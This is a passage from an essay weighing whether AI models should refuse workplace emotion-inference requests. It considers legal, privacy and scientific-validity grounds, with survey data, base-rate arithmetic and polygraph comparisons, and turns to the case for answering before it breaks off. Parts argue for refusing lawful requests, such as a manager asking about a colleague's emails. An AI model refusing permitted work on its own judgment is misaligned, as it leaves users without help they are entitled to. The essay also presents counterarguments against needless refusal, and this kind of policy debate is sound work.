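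A simple worldwide rule can also forbid things that neither law forbids. Suppose a manager wants to infer from a freelancer's emails whether the freelancer is annoyed. The EU ban doesn't apply because the evidence is text, and California's doesn't apply because a freelancer isn't an employee. OpenAI's rule plausibly still covers the freelancer. OpenAI may have good reasons for going further than the law, but it can't claim to be only following the law when it does.

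### Where the law is silent

Most places have no law of this kind. HRKatha, an HR news site, describes state-level restrictions on AI in employment as limited, mentioning Illinois's restrictions on using AI to analyse video interviews and Maryland's on facial recognition. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says that employers' electronic monitoring has "literally no rules of the road".

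An assistant that refused only on legal grounds would therefore tell a manager in Texas which employees look hostile in a video still, but refuse a manager in Spain who uploaded the same picture. Its answer to an employer in Sacramento would also change on 1 January 2027, when AB 1883 will begin to bar the employer from producing emotion scores, even though employees' faces and messages will be no harder to read than they were the day before.

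Defenders of refusing on legal grounds can accept that the rule would vary by place and over time. Laws on gambling and cannabis do too, and few people conclude that companies should write a uniform code for the whole world. If Texans want a ban, their legislature can pass one. But the lack of a ban is weak evidence of what a legislature wants, because it may have rejected one or never discussed the matter. The defence is also harder to make for a product that already refuses many lawful requests for other reasons. A developer could treat the law as a minimum and add its own rules, but it would have to justify those on other grounds, such as privacy or weak scientific evidence.

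### The reasons behind the laws

Legislators relied partly on the same scientific doubts when they wrote the bans. Recital 44 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that gives the reasons for its rules, refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. It names three shortcomings: "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These match, almost word for word, three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues proposed for facial expressions in 2019, leaving out only validity. The European Commission supports its own remarks about accuracy with an article that discusses the Barrett review. The recital also mentions discrimination, intrusion on people's rights and the imbalance of power at work.

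California's record has a similar mixture. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as targeting "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". The committee later called it an open question whether the tools work as advertised, and noted that employers were adopting them anyway. The enacted law has no accuracy test, so an employer couldn't avoid it by proving that its software was always right.

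The law provides a reason to refuse beyond the scientific and privacy concerns it rests on. Legislators weighed the scientific doubts against employers' interests, and their decision binds even people who would have weighed them differently. If someone builds a far better emotion detector next year, the bans will still apply until legislators change them, whereas a refusal based only on weak evidence would no longer be justified.

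The reasons for a law do matter when its wording is unclear, as it is for a pasted thread in California. A court may then ask what the law was for. Inferring emotions from one pasted thread looks harmless if the purpose was to stop continuous monitoring, but it looks like what legislators were worried about if the purpose was to keep unreliable guesses about feelings out of management. An assistant choosing between these readings still has to consider the scientific and privacy questions.

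Text poses the opposite problem in the EU, because the Commission's guidelines clearly exclude it from the ban. The objection in Recital 44 is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. This seems to apply to a curt email too. A developer could cite the recital and extend the ban to written messages, but that would override the Commission's limit. If the developer follows only the law, its assistant should answer when a manager in Paris asks whether an employee sounds angry in her emails, perhaps with a reminder that the GDPR applies to the answer.

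## The case for refusing because feelings at work are private

The manager in Paris who asks whether an employee sounds angry in her emails breaks no ban on emotion inference, at least as the European Commission reads the law. The argument from privacy gives the assistant a reason to refuse her anyway. It has four premises:

1. People are entitled to decide which of their feelings they disclose.
2. An employee can't freely give up that entitlement to an employer who controls her pay.
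3. Inferring her feelings takes what she chose not to say.
4. An assistant that makes the inference takes part in the wrong.

### Deciding what to disclose

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, call the entitlement in the first premise "emotional privacy". They interviewed 15 American workers in 2021. Six knew that their employers used software to infer how they felt, and the other nine imagined such software being added to the monitoring they already had. The interviewees understood why an employer would care how they behaved at work, but objected to it finding out how they felt. One teacher said, "you don't pay me to have conversations about how I'm feeling". She didn't want software to detect that she was happy either, so she wasn't only trying to hide feelings that could get her into trouble.

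Colleagues can see each other's faces, so it may seem odd to call feelings at work private. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers an answer in her theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit its setting. A patient who tells her doctor that she is depressed has kept her privacy, but she loses it if the doctor tells her employer. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, list the five things that define a flow in this theory. Applied to an exhausted employee, they show what changes when a manager asks an assistant instead of asking her:

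| | She tells her manager | The manager asks an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Her exhaustion | Her exhaustion |
| Whom it is about | The employee | The employee |
| Who sends it | The employee | The assistant |
| Who receives it | The manager | The manager |
| On what terms | She chose to say it | She may not know |

A social worker in the interviews drew the same distinction. She accepted staff surveys about feelings because she could choose what to answer, but she disliked the idea of software analyzing how she wrote or how her body reacted.

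The theory has a weakness, because it relies on a setting's existing norms, and those can change. If most employers inferred emotions, employees might come to expect it, and the theory would then give them less reason to object. The first premise therefore needs a basis other than custom. Roemmich and Andalibi suggest that control over who knows our feelings lets us be close to some people and keep our distance from others, and makes us harder to manipulate. Andalibi goes further in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace*, a 2025 article in the magazine Interactions, arguing that privacy over feelings should be a civil right.

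### Consent from someone who needs the job

Consent normally makes this kind of disclosure acceptable, and Anthropic's policy exempts analysis that people have agreed to. The second premise is that an employee's agreement doesn't settle the matter. Of the six interviewees who knew of the monitoring, only one said his employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call centre that wanted to track emotions through webcams, and he said everyone felt obliged to sign because they wanted to keep their jobs. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took a similar view when it considered AB 1883, writing that people presumably shouldn't have to exchange their privacy for a job.

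This premise needs qualifying, because employees agree to their hours and duties under the same pressure, and few people think those agreements are worthless. A more careful version is that pressure matters more when the employer asks for something the job doesn't require. A call centre needs its staff to be polite, which it can check by listening to calls, but it doesn't need to know whether they are secretly unhappy.

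Consent could also mean more if employees could refuse without being penalized, for example if they could switch a tool on for themselves and the employer couldn't see who had done so. An assistant can't check whether those conditions hold when a manager types that her colleague "is fine with this".

### What the inference takes

Many jobs require people to hide their feelings. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labour" for producing or suppressing feelings because the job demands it. Roemmich and colleagues found that workers also use it to protect themselves, since a calm face satisfies the employer and keeps their actual feelings private. One teacher, whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, said she had to control both so that the software wouldn't reveal that she disliked an automated lesson plan.

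An inference can also force out more than the feeling itself. A healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague who hadn't yet told their employer. The employer, which monitored emotions, raised concerns about her negative mood and her lack of warmth towards patients, and she felt she had to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. (This is one person's account of what happened to somebody else, so it shows how such a harm can come about but not how often it does.)

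The fourth premise concerns the assistant's role. In request 1, about whether a colleague is angry or burnt out, the manager already has the messages, and the assistant would supply a conclusion about what they reveal. She could reach her own conclusion in a minute, so a refusal may not protect the employee much. But we don't usually think a doctor may disclose a patient's records just because a determined relative could find out anyway. The premise is weaker when the assistant can't tell that the request comes from an employer, because it can hardly be blamed for taking part in a wrong it couldn't recognise.

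### What workers say

In December 2022 the Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI at work. Seventy per cent opposed employers using face recognition to analyse employees' expressions, and 9% favoured it. According to the trade publication Construction Dive, 61% opposed using AI to track workers' movements, so people seem to dislike expression analysis more than some other kinds of monitoring. The 70% figure doesn't show whether privacy was the reason. Respondents expected such technology to make workers feel inappropriately watched, but also to misinterpret expressions.

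Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, let people give their own reasons. They asked 395 American adults to describe in their own words the benefits and risks of emotion inference at work, and sorted the answers by theme:

- 50.9% raised a loss of privacy.
- 36% raised wrong inferences.
- 33.4% feared unjust decisions about jobs, such as dismissal or a lost promotion.
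- 32% saw no benefit to themselves.
- 30.6% thought it could help employers notice and support people who were struggling.

These percentages count only respondents who raised a theme unprompted, so more than half were probably concerned about privacy. Before answering, respondents had read scenarios in which the technology served mostly helpful purposes, which may have made them more favourable to it. People of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness were deliberately overrepresented in the sample compared with the population.

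Roemmich and Andalibi analysed the same survey's ratings of comfort with each scenario, on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents were told to assume that they had consented and that the employer wouldn't share the results. In a nationally representative sample of 300, average comfort was still only 32.5 for the workplace, compared with about 50 for healthcare. The averages were almost identical in a separate sample of 385 people from minority groups. Most of the discomfort therefore remained despite the assumed consent, as the second premise would predict. In the representative sample, comfort was also about 5 points higher for each extra 10 points of trust in how the employer handled sensitive information.

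The source of the data mattered much less. Respondents were only about 3 to 4 points more comfortable with inferences from speech and text than from faces, even though the European Commission treats a face and an email completely differently. The survey combined written words with tone of voice, though, so it didn't measure how they felt about text alone.

*Feeling unheard* (UMSI News, 2025) summarises a later study of nearly 600 Americans. In all 11 settings the study covered, including work and job interviews, they reported low comfort with software that detects emotions. They were somewhat more comfortable with it detecting happiness or surprise than other emotions.

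Andalibi is an author of all the academic studies here, and she openly argues for regulation. But Pew found similar hostility in a far larger sample. Discomfort alone doesn't show that a practice is wrong, since people also dislike performance reviews. Discomfort matters more under Nissenbaum's theory, where people's expectations are evidence of the norms that an inference might breach.

### Whether better accuracy would help

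Inferring an employee's emotions can expose a feeling she kept to herself or, if the inference is wrong, attribute to her a feeling she doesn't have. Corvite and colleagues therefore argue that harms would remain even if developers fixed the technology's errors and biases, and that greater accuracy could make the loss of privacy worse. Their respondents worried about both exposure and misreading, as did a production team leader whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed. She said that people often misread her face as stern or upset when she was happy, and she expected software to do the same.

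This argument shows that both correct and incorrect inferences can do harm, but not that the harms are equal. Suppose software makes 100 inferences about feelings that employees would rather keep private. At 60% accuracy, it exposes 60 feelings and misrepresents 40. At 90%, it exposes 90 and misrepresents 10. If being misrepresented is twice as bad as being exposed, the improvement reduces the total harm from 140 units to 110. If being exposed is twice as bad, the improvement increases it from 160 to 190. Greater accuracy can therefore reduce or increase the total harm, but even perfect accuracy wouldn't eliminate it.

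Some correct inferences are harmless, as when an employee writes that she is thrilled about a promotion and an assistant reports that she is pleased. The privacy argument applies only to feelings that an employee has held back.

The privacy objection applies less well to wrong inferences. Random guesses about an employee's feelings don't reveal anything she chose not to say, so the harm is closer to a false rumour than to a breach of privacy. She does lose some privacy if she has to correct a guess, because she can't easily show that she isn't angry without explaining how she does feel. But the objection to a very inaccurate system has to rest mainly on its inaccuracy. Improvements in the technology strengthen the privacy objection, even as they weaken the objection that the evidence is poor.

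A third harm is the stress workers may feel when they know software is judging their emotions, whether or not its judgments are accurate. A customer service worker told Roemmich and colleagues that it drained her. This harm applies to continuous monitoring, but not to a manager who pastes a few messages into an assistant without telling anyone. The employee then avoids the stress only because she doesn't know, so she has no chance to object.

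### Managers already read moods

A good manager notices when someone has gone quiet, and most employees would think less of one who didn't. If that is acceptable, it isn't obvious why asking an assistant to infer how an employee feels should be wrong. Defenders of the privacy argument usually respond by pointing to scale, permanent records and power.

Emotion software can assess every message from every employee, whereas a manager notices a few moods a day and forgets most of them. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that employers can now monitor even the tone and pitch of employees' conversations with customers. The software's scores also look like evidence in a dismissal, where a manager's impression would be hard to cite. An audit manager in the interviews, who recalled dismissing a woman without cause, welcomed this. She thought emotion software could provide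 "concrete data" to help "build a case" against someone the company wanted to remove.

A manager's power is a less convincing difference between reading an employee's mood herself and asking an assistant to do it, because she has the same power over the employee's pay either way. That power explains why either reading can do harm, but it doesn't show that the assistant's is worse.

These replies work well against a weekly score for the whole workforce, but less well against request 1, where one manager asks once about one person. The assistant may keep a record of the conversation, and the manager may give its answer more weight than her own hunch, but her request is much closer to asking a colleague, "Does she seem all right to you?" Someone who thinks that question is harmless needs a further reason to object when the manager asks an assistant instead.

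### Messages on the employer's system

Even if an employer owns the chat system and has every right to read what employees write on it, it doesn't obviously have a right to draw any conclusion it likes from their messages. Employees write to one another to get work done, and an assessment of their feelings is new information that they didn't put in the messages. An employer could similarly fit its office chairs with sensors to estimate who is pregnant, but owning the chairs would do little to justify it.

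Ownership does have some effect on how much privacy people can expect. An employee who knows that her employer reads the company chat has less reason to feel betrayed than one whose employer reads her diary. The employer may also need to investigate what she wrote, such as after a complaint of bullying. But the investigator can judge whether her words were abusive without deciding whether she was angry, so such an investigation seldom requires inferring her emotions.

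### Inference that helps the worker

Some of the people Corvite and colleagues surveyed wanted help that emotion inference might provide. One respondent thought a system might spot a relapse of his obsessive-compulsive disorder before he did, so he could act earlier. Another hoped it would alert his employer when he was overworked and burnt out.

The privacy argument can easily accommodate the first hope. If only the employee receives the result, the information never reaches anyone she wanted to keep it from. The second hope is harder to accommodate because the employer has to learn something. The employee could tell his employer himself, but he may not dare to if he fears for his job, and that same fear makes an inference risky. Whether the inference helps him depends on what the employer does next, which neither he nor the assistant controls.

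Danger to life is the clearest case for an exception. Among the 14 workplace purposes that Roemmich and Andalibi tested, respondents were most comfortable with detecting whether employees might harm others. Average comfort was about 6 points higher than for giving the employer general insights into wellbeing, but still below 40, so even here most people were wary. A defender of emotional privacy can accept this exception and keep the principle, just as people accept that a doctor may break confidence to prevent a killing.

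### Averages and small teams

One objection to the privacy argument is that nobody's privacy is at stake if an employer sees only a group's overall mood. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, relies partly on this idea in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). He distinguishes "listening", which employers disclose and aggregate, from "monitoring", which is often secret and leads to punishment. His company sells listening tools, but many workers seem to share his intuition. Respondents in the comfort survey were about 6 points more comfortable with group-level inferences about mental health than with individual ones, although the ratings imply an average of only about 34 out of 100 for the group version.

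Averages protect privacy poorly in small teams. Suppose a manager receives the average mood of her five-person team each week, on a scale from 0 to 10. One week it is 7, so the five scores add up to 35. The next week Ana is on leave and the average rises to 8, so the other four scores add up to 32. If those four scores haven't changed, Ana's score the week before was 3. In a group of 400 with the same average, Ana's absence would raise it only to about 7.01, a change that ordinary variation would hide.

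A minimum group size makes this kind of subtraction harder, but it doesn't help when everyone in the group feels the same way. If an assistant reports that all 12 people on the night shift are exhausted, the manager knows how each of them feels. A large group can also become small when someone asks for more detail. HR might begin with 400 survey comments, then ask for the mood by department, office and length of service, until one category contains three people. The assistant could report the mood across all 400 comments but decline to report it for those three people.

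Andalibi wants regulation to protect emotional data even when nobody can identify the people it describes. Her position has some merit, because an employer that learns its warehouse staff are angry can use this to improve conditions or to prepare for a strike. But that concern is about the employer's power over the group, which is hard to describe as a loss of any one person's privacy.

### The five requests on privacy grounds

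The privacy objection applies most clearly to Request 2, which would record weekly emotion scores for all employees by name and give them no realistic way to refuse. Perfectly accurate scores would still be objectionable, perhaps more so.

The argument also applies to request 3, where a manager uploads stills from a video call to find out who is bored or hostile. The people on the call chose to let colleagues see their faces during a conversation, but they didn't agree to have someone examine the pictures afterwards for feelings they may have been trying to hide.

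The argument also applies to Request 1, though less strongly, because a one-off question resembles what managers already do. The part about burnout is more concerning than the part about anger because it is closer to health records, to which several interviewees compared information about their emotions. The manager could also ask the employee how she is doing, which would respect her choice about what to share.

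This argument mostly does not apply to Request 4, on the mood of 400 anonymous comments, because the employees wrote them for their employer to read and could leave out whatever they liked. It applies only if HR tries to work out who wrote a comment or narrows the results to a handful of people.

The argument gives little reason to refuse request 5. When an employee asks how her own draft comes across, the information is about her, she provides it, and she receives the answer. When she asks about a message from her boss, the feelings are his, but he sent her the message and she has to understand it to do her job. She also has no control over his pay. He still has some emotional privacy, even though he is in charge. If she pasted in six months of his messages and asked whether he was depressed, the first and third premises would apply to him too.

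## The case for refusing because the science does not support the inference

If an assistant tells a manager that an employee is resentful, on the strength of two curt emails, and she isn't, it has exposed no secret. The objection to such an answer is that it is wrong, or right only by luck, and that someone may act on it. As an argument for refusing, this has four premises:

1. The method doesn't show what people take it to show.
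2. Whoever asked will treat the answer as if it did.
3. Someone will judge the employee by it.
4. An honest assistant shouldn't supply a conclusion on those terms.

The first premise depends on research into faces, voices and messages, which on the whole finds a real but loose link between what people feel and what others can observe. High test scores don't prove that a model can infer emotion, because it can score well for the wrong reason. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a paper on how language models process emotion, argues that earlier studies used texts full of explicit emotion words, so the models may only have been spotting keywords. It compares this to a depression screener that works only on patients who say "I am depressed". Employees seldom state their emotions that explicitly when writing to colleagues.

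The second premise is plausible because people often act on results they can't check. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a British case that began in 2014, when journalists found foreign students cheating on English tests by having other people sit them. The testing company used voice recognition to look for impostors and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it didn't have the expertise to validate these results. Experts on opposing sides later put the error rate between 1% and 30%.

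In some cases, but not all, someone will judge the employee by the answer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1883, the California Federation of Labor Unions told legislators about software that monitored whether call-centre workers sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors then received a report on which workers had needed the most suggestions. An employee who asks how her own draft sounds, as in request 5, isn't judging anybody, so the argument barely applies.

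OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be honest, and the fourth premise follows from this if the answer would present a guess as a finding. The premise would be much weaker if a warning reliably stopped readers from trusting the guess too much.

### Does the product work?

Raji and colleagues think that AI's critics, like its sellers, tend to assume it works. For example, a campaigner who warns that software will let employers read workers' emotions is repeating the vendor's claim. Weighing a product's benefits against its harms, including the loss of privacy, makes sense only if the product works. Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market.

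Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause, and their list begins with tasks that no software could do. Some are "conceptually impossible" because the data have no plausible connection to the thing predicted, as with software meant to detect criminality from a face. Others are "practically impossible" because the thing is real but nobody has the data to measure it. They discuss emotion detection under the first heading, but the second seems to fit better. Anger does sometimes make people scowl, so there is a connection, but a picture of a scowl leaves out most of what an onlooker would need to know. The difference matters because someone with better data might succeed at a practically impossible task.

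Stark and Hutson (2022) go further in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, calling for a ban on all software that infers people's character, abilities or prospects from their bodies or behaviour, including emotion analysis. They call such software physiognomic, after the discredited practice of judging character from appearance. They argue that safeguards such as consent and human review would only make it look respectable, and ask readers to imagine phrenologists measuring skulls throughout public life today while a supervisor checks their work.

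The comparison doesn't fit some kinds of emotion inference, because a feeling can briefly change a face or voice, while the shape of a skull has no bearing on honesty. But it does fit part of request 3, in which a manager wants to know from video stills who is hostile. Hostility is a lasting tendency, so she is asking the assistant to judge character from a face.

In April 2021, Kate Crawford, who wrote *The Atlas of AI*, argued in the journal Nature for regulating emotion-reading tools. She warned that companies were using the pandemic to push unproven tools into schools and workplaces, NDTV reported. She urged people to reject the "phrenological impulse", meaning the use of unverified systems to interpret inner states. She also wrote about SPOT, an American airport screening programme meant to pick out travellers who showed stress, fear or deception. According to Futurism, it cost $900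 million and there is no evidence that it ever worked.

Crawford's use of "unverified" could allow a system that passes an independent audit. Stark and Hutson would object even to that system, because they hold that reliable judgements of this kind are impossible and would be unjust anyway. Their objection is partly moral, so it would still apply however much accuracy improved.

### How this ground differs from law and privacy

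A still from a video call is equally weak evidence of an employee's emotions in Texas and in Spain, so if an assistant refuses because the inference is unsound, its reason applies wherever the employee works. The reason also applies if she consents, since agreeing to an inference doesn't make it more accurate.

A refusal based on weak science should end if the inference becomes reliable enough. The same applies case by case, so the assistant can report a feeling that an employee states plainly in her messages. The privacy argument allows that too. But if she has told her manager that all is well and her messages make it plain that she is miserable, privacy is still a reason to refuse, while the scientific objection no longer applies.

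### How many flagged employees are distressed

Even a fairly accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 50 are distressed. Software that scans everyone's messages flags 70% of the distressed employees and 20% of the rest. It therefore flags 35 people who are distressed (70% of 50) and 190 who are not (20% of 950), so only 16% of the 225 people flagged are distressed.

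The flags carry some information, since 35 of the 225 flagged employees are distressed, compared with about 11 in a random group of that size. But a manager who assumes that a flagged employee is distressed will be wrong more than five times in six. The software's overall accuracy hides this error rate. It classifies 795 of the 1,000 employees correctly, while someone who assumed that nobody was distressed would be correct for 950.

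The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common distress is among the people the software assesses. With the same software and the same error rates, the figures change like this:

| Distressed employees per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged employees who are distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 3% |
| 50 | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% |

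The polygraph has the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. A test more accurate than any real polygraph, set to catch 8 of the spies, would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold for failing would cut the false alarms to 39 but catch only 2 spies. In another of the review's calculations, a person who fails has an 81% chance of being a liar if half of those tested are lying, but only a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is.

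This seems to favour request 1 over request 2. A manager who asks whether a particular colleague is angry or burnt out may already have grounds for concern, so the base rate for people like that colleague could be well above 5%. A weekly score for the whole workforce doesn't have this advantage. But the manager's concern helps only if it comes from something other than the messages she pastes. If their curt tone worried her and the assistant then flags the same tone, she counts the same evidence twice by treating its answer as confirmation.

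How much error is tolerable depends on what the employer does with a flag. At a base rate of 5%, the software wrongly flags about 5.4 people for each distressed person it finds. Acting on the flags therefore does more good than harm only if it helps a distressed employee more than 5.4 times as much as it harms one who is fine. An email about a counselling service may pass that test, because a contented employee loses only a few seconds reading it. Emailing everybody would be about as easy, and would also reach the 15 distressed employees the software missed. Taking flagged people off a client account almost certainly fails the test, and may harm the distressed ones as well.

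The errors may also fall on the same people each time. Someone who writes bluntly by habit could be among the 190 every week. The University of Michigan School of Information describes research in which job seekers similarly worried that systems would expect women to smile more and not recommend those who didn't.

The National Research Council advised agencies that, if they screened employees by polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as a basis for personnel action. Doctors treat imperfect screening tests similarly, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, which polygraph examiners cannot. An employer who suspects that an employee is distressed has a rough equivalent in asking her. She may not answer frankly, but the employer can ask without software flagging her first.

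### How much dispute is enough

Scientists have long disputed how people show emotions, which does not mean that the inference has been refuted. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the conclusions as still debated some 150 years after Darwin wrote on the subject. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review of research on faces, set out the disagreement in an essay republished by Pocket. Both sides accept that people's faces vary when they feel a given emotion, but they disagree about whether there is enough uniformity to detect what someone is feeling.

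The evidence also differs between emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity, and anger was not one of them. By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish what people experience. A single judgment about "the science" is therefore too general to settle what an assistant should do.

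It seems sensible for an assistant to refuse to infer an employee's emotions unless someone has shown that the method works for judging individuals from the kind of evidence provided. If it refused wherever experts disagreed, it would have little to say about diet, economics or most of psychology, and if it refused only what researchers had refuted, it would have to apply any untested method. An assistant can require this evidence without taking a side on whether emotional expressions are universal. A researcher may believe that angry people everywhere tend to scowl and still doubt that a frame from a video call shows who is hostile.

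A developer isn't an ideal judge of whether a method has met the burden, because it may want to sell the feature or avoid bad publicity. Raji and colleagues admit that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice. A developer could rely on an outside review instead of its own judgment, and name the review so that critics could challenge the evidence. One model is the National Research Council committee that used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy, explained why nearly all of them probably overstated it, and published its reasoning.

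An assistant that tells a manager her colleague is angry takes a side in the scientific dispute. Declining to say so commits the developer to less, because it doesn't deny that the colleague is angry, or even that her face shows it. Defenders of refusing only on legal grounds will say that a private company shouldn't settle the dispute for all its users, but that objection applies to answering as well as to refusing.

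### Polygraphs, handwriting and job interviews

Employers use many other methods with weak or disputed support. If an assistant applied those methods, its refusal to infer emotions would look arbitrary. It helps to distinguish explaining a method from applying it to somebody.

The polygraph is the closest parallel, because the examiner infers a mental state from bodily signs that have other causes, such as anxiety about the test. The National Research Council called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". It nevertheless concluded that, for specific incidents and people untrained in beating the test, the polygraph tells lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It judged the method too inaccurate for employers to rely on in screening staff. By the argument from invalidity, an assistant should explain how polygraphs work but shouldn't read an employee's chart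 and say whether she lied. The law has drawn a line here as well. In the United States, as IT World Canada noted, private companies may not use the polygraph although the government may. (The ban on companies has some exceptions.)

An assistant should treat graphology, the reading of character from handwriting, the same way. It can describe the history of graphology, but it shouldn't use a scanned letter to tell an employer that an applicant is unreliable.

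The case for refusing is less clear with Myers-Briggs types. Many psychologists doubt that people fall neatly into the questionnaire's 16 personality types. But the questionnaire works from people's own answers, so an assistant that explains an employee's result to her is mostly summarising what she said about herself. It would be different if a manager pasted in her emails and asked the assistant to guess her type before deciding on a promotion.

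Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, are the hardest case for the argument. Psychologists have long doubted how well they predict performance, yet employers everywhere rely on them. Few people would want an assistant to refuse to help a manager write up her interview notes, so weak validity can't be a sufficient reason for refusing.

The interview notes record what the candidate said about the work, which a still from a video does not. An assistant can tie each point in its summary to one of her answers, and suggest that the manager ask every candidate the same questions. If the manager asks whether the candidate was secretly hostile, the assistant has no such answers to support a judgment, so to be consistent it must respond as it would to request 3.

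Whether an assistant should refuse also depends on the stakes. A writer at McGill University gave a selfie to an app that claims to read character from the face. Its report described him as a bear, a "watchful, steady guardian", and said his broad jawline showed long-term commitment. This is physiognomy, but he knew that, and the report described no one else. The second and third premises therefore fail, and an assistant could reasonably play the same game with a user who wanted to. Both premises would hold if an employer ran applicants' photographs through the app.

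### The manager's own guess

A manager whose assistant refuses to infer how a colleague feels will still guess, and she may guess badly. On this view, critics should compare the assistant with the manager, not with perfect knowledge. If the assistant is somewhat more accurate than she is, refusing leaves her with more errors and perhaps more prejudice.

Anyone who cares about accuracy has to take this objection seriously, and a defender of refusal can't answer it by listing the assistant's mistakes. In the invented company, a manager who caught half of the distressed employees and wrongly suspected 30% of the rest would miss more distressed employees and wrongly suspect more of the others than the software would.

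But the comparison isn't always available. No manager forms a weekly impression of 1,000 people's feelings, so request 2 would mostly create new judgements instead of improving old ones. In request 1 the manager does have an impression, and she also knows things the assistant doesn't, perhaps that her colleague is curt with everyone or that a project collapsed on Tuesday. She could type some of this in, but the assistant's answer would then depend partly on what she thought worth mentioning.

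A method can be more accurate than guessing and still not be worth using. The National Research Council argued that screening people with a polygraph may be worse than not screening them, even if the polygraph beats guesswork, because of the harm its errors do. One such harm is false confidence. A manager who doubts her own hunches but trusts the assistant's answers could act on more mistakes than before, even if the assistant is modestly more accurate than she is.

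Managers also differ in whom they misread, so an employee whose manner puts off one boss may get on well with the next. If all her bosses consult the same model and it misreads her manner, she will face the same mistake in every job. A model could therefore leave some employees much worse off even if it were right slightly more often than the average manager.

The manager's guess is therefore a fair standard for the assistant when she would otherwise guess about the same person, with the same consequences. Meeting that standard would weaken the case for refusing request 1 but have little effect on the case for refusing request 2. In either case, the manager could talk to the employee instead of guessing or asking the assistant.

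### If the tools improve

Critics point out that this argument for refusing would no longer hold if the technology improved. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that many researchers think algorithms can't consistently read the subtleties of expression "yet, anyway". A developer that refuses only because the inference is poor in effect tells vendors what to fix. Vendors may respond by collecting more data, such as webcam video, heart rates and years of messages, so a refusal meant to protect employees could lead to closer surveillance of them. Stark and Hutson raise this worry about calls for better data, which they say would require an "unconscionable expansion" of data collection.

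One reply is that a refusal based on evidence ought to change when the evidence does. A developer that kept calling the science weak after it had become strong would be dishonest. Raji and colleagues treat checking whether a product works as a first step, so a system that passes is still open to objections about privacy and power.

Another reply is that emotion inference may improve more slowly than AI in general. A more capable model can use evidence better, but it can't recover information that a picture doesn't contain. Similarly, the National Research Council expected only modest gains from investment in the polygraph because the bodily signs it measures are ambiguous.

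It is also difficult to prove that a workplace tool works. Researchers would have to compare its output with employees' honest reports of how they feel, and employees have reason to hide the feelings their employer most wants to detect. An employer who could get honest reports would have little need for the tool. Researchers could partly get around this by promising volunteers confidentiality, checking the tool against their reports and then selling it to other employers. They would still have to show that it worked on people who hadn't volunteered and who knew their employer was monitoring them.

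Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that part of the uncertainty will never go away. He defines the meaning of an emotional message or face as the spread of labels that a population of observers would give it. Suppose five people read an email, and three call it annoyed and two call it neutral. Asking 500 people would show more precisely how opinion divides, but if the email is ambiguous, they would still disagree. He concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say on what it means, and that a system must not, because it can't determine the answer.

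Inoshita's argument doesn't justify a permanent refusal. Disagreement among observers shows that the email is ambiguous to them, but other evidence might still reveal how its author feels. Inoshita also objects only to treating a system's output as authoritative, and would let the system offer an interpretation if the person it describes could correct or reject it. In request 1, the manager may never tell her colleague that she asked, so the colleague might not get that chance.

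A developer that would refuse even a perfectly accurate inference should say so at the start and give privacy as the reason. If it mentions only accuracy, an employer who comes back with a well-tested tool can fairly object to being refused again.

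## The case for answering and stating the limits

Someone can accept that two curt emails don't show resentment and still think the assistant should answer the manager who asks about them. She already suspects something, and if the assistant refuses, she never hears how little supports her suspicion. It could instead point out that both emails went out just before a deadline and that people write short emails for many reasons, which would give her reason to doubt her suspicion. Her guess may or may not be more accurate than a model's, but a refusal leaves it unexamined.

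Reading tone is also ordinary office work. Colleagues ask each other whether an email sounds cross, and an assistant that edits drafts can't make a message warmer without judging how warm it already is. Defenders of answering think people who rely on a disputed method need information about it. An assistant can explain the polygraph's error rates without interpreting anyone's test. With tone, it can also use the manager's own example to show her where the inference fails.

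AI developers have their own arguments against needless refusal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that rules can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal, and it tells Claude that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a company that trained its models to choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's view of what is good for society, would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Both companies nevertheless restrict emotion inference in their usage policies. Their arguments show at most that a refusal needs a justification, just as an answer does.

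### Refusing harmless requests

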